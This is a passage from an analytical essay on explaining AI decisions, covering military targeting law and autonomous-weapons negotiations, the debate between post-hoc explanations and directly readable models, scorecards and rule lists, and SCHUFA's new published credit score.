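*Distinction* is the duty to tell military targets from civilians. Sullivan thinks AI has the most promise here, since it may find patterns faster and more accurately than people do. Civilians who lose their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting are difficult to identify. A US Navy handbook that he quotes says international law doesn't define direct participation, and calls for an honest determination based on all the relevant facts available. A commander can hardly make that determination without knowing which facts produced the AI's recommendation.

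Suppose a system flags a man as a fighter, and an attribution gives most of the weight to his frequent calls to a known commander. This gives an officer something useful to check, since the man might be the commander's doctor. But the officer also needs to know whether the system would still flag him without the calls. If his visits to a certain building are enough by themselves to flag him, an innocent explanation for the calls won't remove the flag, and someone has to look into the visits as well.

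*Proportionality* in an attack requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the concrete and direct military advantage. (In the law on resorting to force, the word refers to the scale of the whole defensive response.) Sullivan notes that military advantage changes over the course of the war, and that Germany has ruled out "abstract calculations" of it. An attribution such as "target value +40, civilians nearby −15" would not help much, because it gives neither the number of civilians at risk nor the advantage expected. The commander needs separate estimates of both, with the evidence for each. If the law requires a human to make this judgement, even a perfect explanation of how the model weighed the two cannot replace it.

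*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify a target and taking constant care to spare civilians as conditions change. Counterfactuals are most useful for this. If the system would not have flagged a building without the vehicles parked outside, someone should check the building again when the vehicles leave.

An explanation of the model can't reveal every mistake, though. In 2015, US forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. They had meant to hit a similar building nearby. According to *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), one of the aircrew asked beforehand whether the people outside might be civilians. The person directing them from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. That answer assumed the crew was looking at the right compound. A faithful attribution for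 the intended building wouldn't have revealed the error either, because the error was in matching that building to the view from the aircraft.

### Are human reasons any better?

Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a US Army reserve lawyer, uses Kunduz to argue that human commanders often can't supply true explanations, although people who demand explanations from machines tend to assume that commanders can.

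In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. When asked why, none of them mentioned the words. They said they liked the box, or that their mothers used it. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter then sometimes secretly gave them the wrong picture. Only a quarter of those given the wrong picture noticed. The others readily explained why they preferred the woman they had not chosen.

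Kovite's military example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. He gave good reasons. Five missiles were too few for a real attack, the system was new, the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and ground radar had detected nothing. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite suspects influenced his decision more than the reasons did.

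Her comparison is fair, since an opaque model should not have to meet a standard that officers don't meet. But her conclusion that explainable AI may be easier to understand and correct than a human mind depends on the explanations being faithful. A post-hoc explanation can have the same defect as the students' answers, because a separate process constructs it after the decision. Machines do have one clear advantage, because a government can rerun a model with one input changed but cannot rerun Petrov's decision with radar confirmation added to the warning.

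Petrov's reasons were also useful because anyone could check whether the radar had seen missiles, even if his gut feeling came first. Similarly, other states judging a use of force mostly need to know whether the facts justified it. A true account of why an algorithm gave a warning does not make the resulting attack lawful.

William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, accepts in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that people make mistakes, but says that others can usually identify, understand and learn from them. With AI, he says, that may take too long or prove impossible. This is in some tension with Kovite's evidence, though investigators can use radio recordings, orders and maps as well as what people report about their own minds, as the account of Kunduz shows.

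Boothby also asks whether good test results could replace an explanation. He worries that a system may get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in use with disastrous results. He suspects states will treat trust as a matter of degree and set different thresholds for different tasks. For a decision to go to war or use a nuclear weapon, he suggests the required score might be ten out of ten. It is hard to see how a warning system could reach that score, because there are so few past attacks to test it against.

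Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks people overrate explanations on the battlefield. Many autonomous weapons in use today, such as anti-radiation missiles that home in on a radar's radio signals, contain no AI. Explanations help engineers design opaque systems and find their faults, but when a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. When a person does supervise, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long to read.

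Wood fears that explanations could do harm by becoming a "check box" for approval, so that armed forces give complex systems to people with too little training on them. He compares the right relationship between a soldier and a system to that between a soldier and a combat dog, where the handler can't see into the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it will misbehave. He also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. He attributes the shootdown to poor teamwork between people and machines, and thinks better communication would have prevented it without any explanation of the ship's combat system.

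Wood's argument is strong for an operator with seconds to decide, but much weaker for justifying an attack to another state. An ally doesn't have years of experience with the warning system and can't gain it during a crisis. Wood also assumes that the people who build and use these systems are trying in good faith to obey the law, which other states often doubt. And he thinks explanations are useful for fault-finding, which an inquiry after an attack resembles.

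### Trying LIME on a chess program

Researchers can't experiment with real wars, so they test explanation methods on substitutes. A NATO paper tried LIME on a chess program, using chess as a stand-in for strategic decisions. Chess is attractive because strong programs are opaque, and anyone can change a position and have the program evaluate it again.

To explain a chess program's move, LIME can treat each piece as a feature and remove pieces at random. This doesn't work for the king, because a position without one is illegal and the program can't evaluate it sensibly. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapts LIME by moving pieces to other squares as well as removing them, so that the king can get a weight too. In a test on 102 chess puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as the best existing ones.

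However, moving a piece and removing it produce weights with different meanings. Moving a king shows how much its square matters, while removing a rook shows how much having the rook matters. Warning systems have the same difficulty. An analyst can delete an intercept from the file, but deleting the neighbour's army would create a case as meaningless as a board without a king. It would be more useful to edit the file so that the army is 100 kilometres further back from the border.

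Good results in chess are only weak support for using an explanation method in military cases. A puzzle has a known solution, so researchers can check whether the method picks out the pieces that matter. Both players see the whole board, neither can falsify what is on it, and the rules don't change during the game. Failure would be more informative, since a method that can't identify the important pieces under such easy conditions is unlikely to do better with disputed intelligence.

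### What states do and what they have promised

States already use AI in war, but there is little public evidence about how they explain it. Sullivan cites press reports on an Israeli system called Habsora, or "the Gospel". Israeli military officials credited it with raising the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. That increase is not a reason for choosing any single target. Deeks and colleagues reported in 2018 that the UN, the CIA and the US Defense Department were trying to anticipate conflicts from public data. They cite no government that has defended an attack by publishing a model's weights. Their list of weighted factors is still a proposal, as are Hill and Blair's cross-checks between systems.

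The existing commitments are general. Sullivan reports that NATO's first AI strategy made "Explainability and Traceability" a core principle and required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The revised strategy of 2024 kept the principles but set no goals for achieving explainability. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and several other countries adopted in November 2023, is not legally binding and doesn't mention explainability. It calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. A state could meet that standard by keeping excellent records of how it built a neural network and still be unable to explain why the network flagged a particular building.

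The UN talks cover weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that AI may make such weapons harder to predict or explain, but that humanitarian law already applies to them. States disagree about whether to add specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus.

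On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. According to the chair's summary in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, one element requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons concerned in different circumstances. This is closer to predictability than to explanation. An operator may understand that a missile will attack any active radar in an area but be unable to find out why it attacked one radar rather than another. The requirement also doesn't oblige a state to explain a particular attack to anyone else.

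At a consultation in January, some participants complained that the draft omitted the group's previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In September, Austria welcomed the consensus but objected that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

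The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

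Even a binding treaty might not cover the warning system in the example. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target. A program that reads satellite images and reports 90% to a president has no weapon attached and does not engage targets. If the final instrument keeps that description, a government could go to war on the program's advice without having to explain itself to anyone under the new rules.

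## Choosing between an approximate explanation and a model that can be read directly

A lender could avoid most of the trouble with post-hoc explanations by scoring applicants with a model that people can read. Rudin thinks anyone making high-stakes decisions should do so, on the grounds that "explanations must be wrong". The argument has five steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to the main model's calculation would be equal to the main model.
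2. Nobody would then need the main model as well, and it would have been interpretable all along.
3. So an explanation of a real black box must differ from it somewhere.
4. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the reader doesn't know which.
5. The reader therefore can't trust the explanation, or the black box behind it.

The first three steps work for surrogates, because Rudin defines an explanation as a second model meant to copy most of the first model's behaviour. They don't work for a statement about one part of that behaviour, such as the counterfactual about the missed payment. That statement is incomplete but exactly true, and it misleads only people who use it to draw conclusions about what it leaves out.

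The fourth step depends on access to the main model. An applicant can't tell whether her own explanation is wrong, but someone who can query the model can check by changing her file. The fifth step goes too far, since a bad explanation is not evidence that the model predicts badly. The argument also doesn't cover models that are simple but secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it.

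A surrogate's weights still can't be a complete and correct account of a complicated model, and a reader without access to the model can't find the errors. Rudin suggests calling such weights "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That change would be easy, and it might have prevented some of the confusion over ProPublica's regression.

Rudin's other objections don't depend on the claim that explanations must be wrong. One concerns relevant facts that the model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. A judge with a readable score would see that the charge was missing, but a list of the features that mattered wouldn't reveal the omission. Counterfactuals don't solve this either. If a loan officer learns that the refused applicant has just found a better-paid job, "without the missed payment, 40" doesn't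 show how much the job should count.

Another objection is that complicated scores invite clerical errors. If staff enter 130 answers and get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of questionnaires contain a mistake. With twelve answers it is 11%. (COMPAS's owner disputes that most of its questions affect the risk score.)

### A defence from medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still be useful. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false.

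Their best evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when they also saw a heat map than with the system alone. Experts with explanations were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Another study, by Wang and Yin, found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

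Hatherley and colleagues also report several experiments that support the critics. Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Vered and colleagues found that explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept automated advice without checking it, and Jesus and colleagues found cases in which people and AI together did worse with explanations than without them. Ghassemi and colleagues add that even a perfect account of how a model reached a diagnosis doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2025) is less hopeful than in the joint article and concludes that post-hoc methods can't currently overcome the opacity of medical AI.

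Much of this disagreement is about what the explanation is for. A hospital that wants to miss fewer lesions can measure whether heat maps help its own radiologists do that, even if the maps are unfaithful. But the X-ray result doesn't help a patient who wants to know why the system missed her tumour, because better decisions don't show that the maps were faithful.

### What readable models look like

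People have designed points-based scoring systems by hand since at least 1928, when one appeared for predicting parole violations, and doctors have devised hundreds. Rudin's examples come from software that searches for the best scoring system.

A *scorecard* adds up a few whole-number points. In one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years, two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds a point, and release at 40 or over subtracts one. Two further items, both about prior arrests, can add a point each. The total corresponds to a risk:

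| Points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The software searches whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the set with the smallest prediction error plus a penalty for each feature used. Even with this kind of model, an explanation in percentages needs a reference input, because a second point raises the risk by 23.1 percentage points but a fourth raises it by only 7.2.

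A *rule list* is a short series of if-then statements. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, finds the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. For the Broward County data that ProPublica used, CORELS produced three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The model predicts no arrest for everyone else.

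A defence lawyer reading this list could immediately object that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. An attribution might have shown sex as one small weight among many.

An *additive model* has the same form as Tan and colleagues' mimics, with one curve for each feature:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The loan score is a model of this kind, with 40DM as an extra term for one pair of features. The curves here produce the decision, rather than imitating another model's scores as the mimics' curves did, so the explanation matches the model exactly.

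### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. Three cases support this:

- In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.
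- The three-rule list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data. This is a weaker comparison than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It shows that COMPAS gains little from its length, but not that a modern boosted-tree model would gain little.
- In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms were within 1% of one another on a fixed data set. Reading the models helped the researchers find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

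Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. A finite data set usually allows many models that are about equally accurate, and if that group is large and varied enough, it probably includes a readable one. The second lender's score, 30D + 30M, is a small example, since it has no interaction term but makes the same decisions as the original formula. Rudin only suspects, however, that this holds for real data.

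This evidence dates from 2019 or earlier, so it can't show how readable models compare with newer methods. Rudin also develops the kind of model that the evidence favours. The FICO result counts against Zest AI's claim that simpler models refuse more people who would have repaid, but it comes from only one data set. FinRegLab's complex models used 652 features, and a scorecard with that many would no longer be readable.

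A lender can test whether a complex model is more accurate than a readable one for its own customers by building both and running them on the same past cases. Suppose the models disagree on 400 of 10,000 cases, and the complex model is right in 210 of these and the readable one in 190. The complex model is then right in 20 more cases, a lead of 0.2 percentage points. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large, since the standard error of the gap is √400, or 20 cases.

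### Images and language

Scorecards and rule lists don't work for pictures, because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The weighted sum of these similarities is the network's actual calculation, and Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the ordinary networks it was built from. This improves on a heat map, which can look much the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". But a deep network still measures the similarity, so a reader can see which heads the network matched but not which features of them it compared.

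No model that can be read directly, such as a scorecard, can replace a general-purpose language model. Even circuit tracing gave its developers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People who need a language model's capabilities have to rely on testing and on any partial explanations that pass the tests.

Rudin accepts that post-hoc methods can find faults in such networks. Zech and colleagues discovered that their X-ray network was detecting the word "portable", printed on the images to describe the equipment. Rudin thinks even a black box with explanations would have revealed this.

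### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, a German credit agency that holds data on about 68 million people, switched to a score that people can add up themselves. The old method used about 250 data attributes according to a law firm's client alert on Mondaq, or 100 criteria according to the regional newspaper Hallo Wochenende.

Conference slides by Blasek (2025) show that under the old system SCHUFA told people the name of its method, such as logistic regression, but not which facts counted or how much. They also received a general score that differed from the ones SCHUFA sold to banks and shops. Now, according to SCHUFA, individuals and companies see the same number, which runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. These seven account for 779 of the 999 points:

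| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 (settled default) | 264 (no default) |
| Current-account and credit-card enquiries in the past year | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) |
| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) |
| Time at current address | 0 (up to seven months) | 94 (20 years or more) |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under six months) | 81 (15 years or more) |
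| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 (under three months) | 69 (20 years or more) |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0 (none) | 55 (at least one) |

A person who moves house after 20 years at the same address can work out from this table that the move lowers the score by 94 points, whatever else is in the file. The points don't interact, so nobody has to decide how to divide a joint effect. The sum doesn't apply while a default remains unsettled, because SCHUFA then calculates no score.

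Outsiders can also check claims about the score. SCHUFA says it cut the weight of enquiries from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. The two enquiry criteria can contribute 216 of the 999 points, or 22%, so the new figure is about right. The alert on Mondaq lists the consumer's age as a criterion, but SCHUFA says it is not one, according to the consumer finance site Biallo. The alert also leaves out time at the current address, although SCHUFA has a page on that criterion.

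Age still has an indirect effect. SCHUFA gives full points for a credit card only if it is at least 15 years old, and for a bank contract only if it is at least 20 years old. A 22-year-old who opened both at 18 can't get full points for either. Because the points are published, a young applicant can identify the problem without fitting a surrogate, though proving unlawful discrimination would take more.

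### What the points don't explain

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score between March and May 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026) warns that the complaints can't be used to judge how common the problems are, but they do show what people still wanted to know. A man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts scored 695. Another person asked what his home had to do with his finances. Others said that their rating had dropped when the new system came in, although nothing in their lives had changed, and that SCHUFA answered their questions with general information.

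These people could look up what lowered their score, but not why SCHUFA assigned those points. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by saying that "the statistics show" a higher risk of payment problems among people who have recently moved, and it gives a similar reason for property loans. To judge whether the address should be worth 94 points or 40, an outsider would need the default rates and the method that turned them into points. A readable new score also can't explain why someone's rating changed, because that requires reading the old score too, and it doesn't show how many points a particular lender requires.

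In its introduction to the score, SCHUFA mentions changes in consumer behaviour since 2016 and the demand for transparency, but doesn't compare the accuracy of the old and new scores. vzbv has no accuracy figures either, and asks how anyone will ensure that the data and models are valid. The case shows that a national credit agency can use a readable score, but not whether that score predicts less accurately. From November 2026, a new section of Germany's data protection act will regulate scoring more fully.

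Publishing the points also lets people act on them, and some told the consumer organisations that they felt forced to avoid switching providers. Rudin argues that this isn't a problem for a well-designed score, because the actions that improve it should also make someone a better borrower. SCHUFA now counts several bank enquiries within 28 days as one, which brings its treatment of comparison shopping closer to that standard. The address criterion doesn't meet it, because turning down a better flat to protect 94 points doesn't make anyone more likely to pay their bills.

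### Proposals to limit post-hoc explanations

Rudin makes two proposals for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box if a readable model with the same performance exists. A regulator would have to decide what counts as the same performance and who has to search for the readable model. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems the better place to start, because the organisation would have to try a readable model and publish a number that others could question. It could still build a poor readable model on purpose, so a regulator would need to see how the model was built.

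In *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) object that governments demand "explainability" without specifying whether a post-hoc explanation is enough. They want policies to distinguish models that are explainable by design from those explained afterwards, especially where the risks are high, and to judge explanations by whether people understand them and whether they are complete and correct. The distinction is useful, but they could gain from rules that discourage post-hoc methods. They are the chief executive, chief data scientist and chief technology officer of PolyML, a machine-learning company, and an appendix presents a "novel technique" for building explainable models. The paper also leaves out generative AI, where a readable alternative is hardest to find.

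*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with more than 40 authors, calls the attempt to build users' trust through post-hoc explanations paradoxical and proposes replacing it with certification. Experts in each field would agree on tests and certify systems based on the results, while engineers would continue to study how models work inside. Afroogh and colleagues still see a use for post-hoc tools in debugging.

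Part of their case is true by definition. They define a post-hoc explanation as the product of a second model that is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This definition excludes a counterfactual that someone has checked on the main model. An applicant also can't learn from certification why a lender refused her, since a model that is right 95% of the time may have been wrong about her. Most of them work at universities, but some work at Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Google DeepMind and Sony. Companies that develop opaque models would find it easier to comply with a rule that requires tests than with one that requires readable models.

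### Deciding which to use

An organisation that needs a model for a new kind of decision could go through these steps before it buys or builds one:

1. Write down what people will ask about the decisions. "Would I have got the loan without the missed payment?" takes one query to the real model, however complicated it is. "Can I recalculate my score?" and "What did you leave out?" call for a readable model.
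2. Consider what a mistake would do. If it could cost someone their liberty, health or home, start with a readable model and require evidence before choosing anything else. If the worst result is a badly sorted photo album, choose the more accurate model and use post-hoc explanations to look for faults.
3. Measure the accuracy lost. Put real effort into the readable model, test both on the same new cases, and look at each affected group separately. Then convert the gap into decisions. One percentage point on 50,000 applications a year is 500 more mistakes. If the gap is no larger than chance would produce, use the readable model.
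4. Find out who could check the complex model. If a regulator or an opposing expert can submit changed files, the organisation can test each reason it gives, and so can they. If no outsider can, nobody can challenge its explanations, and it shouldn't use the model for high-stakes decisions when a readable one would do the job.

A lender with 30 well-prepared features and a gap of 0.2 percentage points would choose a scorecard. A hospital reading chest X-rays would probably choose a neural network, because no scorecard can read an image. It should test the network on its own patients and keep the heat maps only if its radiologists do better with them. If a patient asks why the network missed her tumour, the hospital shouldn't offer her the heat map as the reason.
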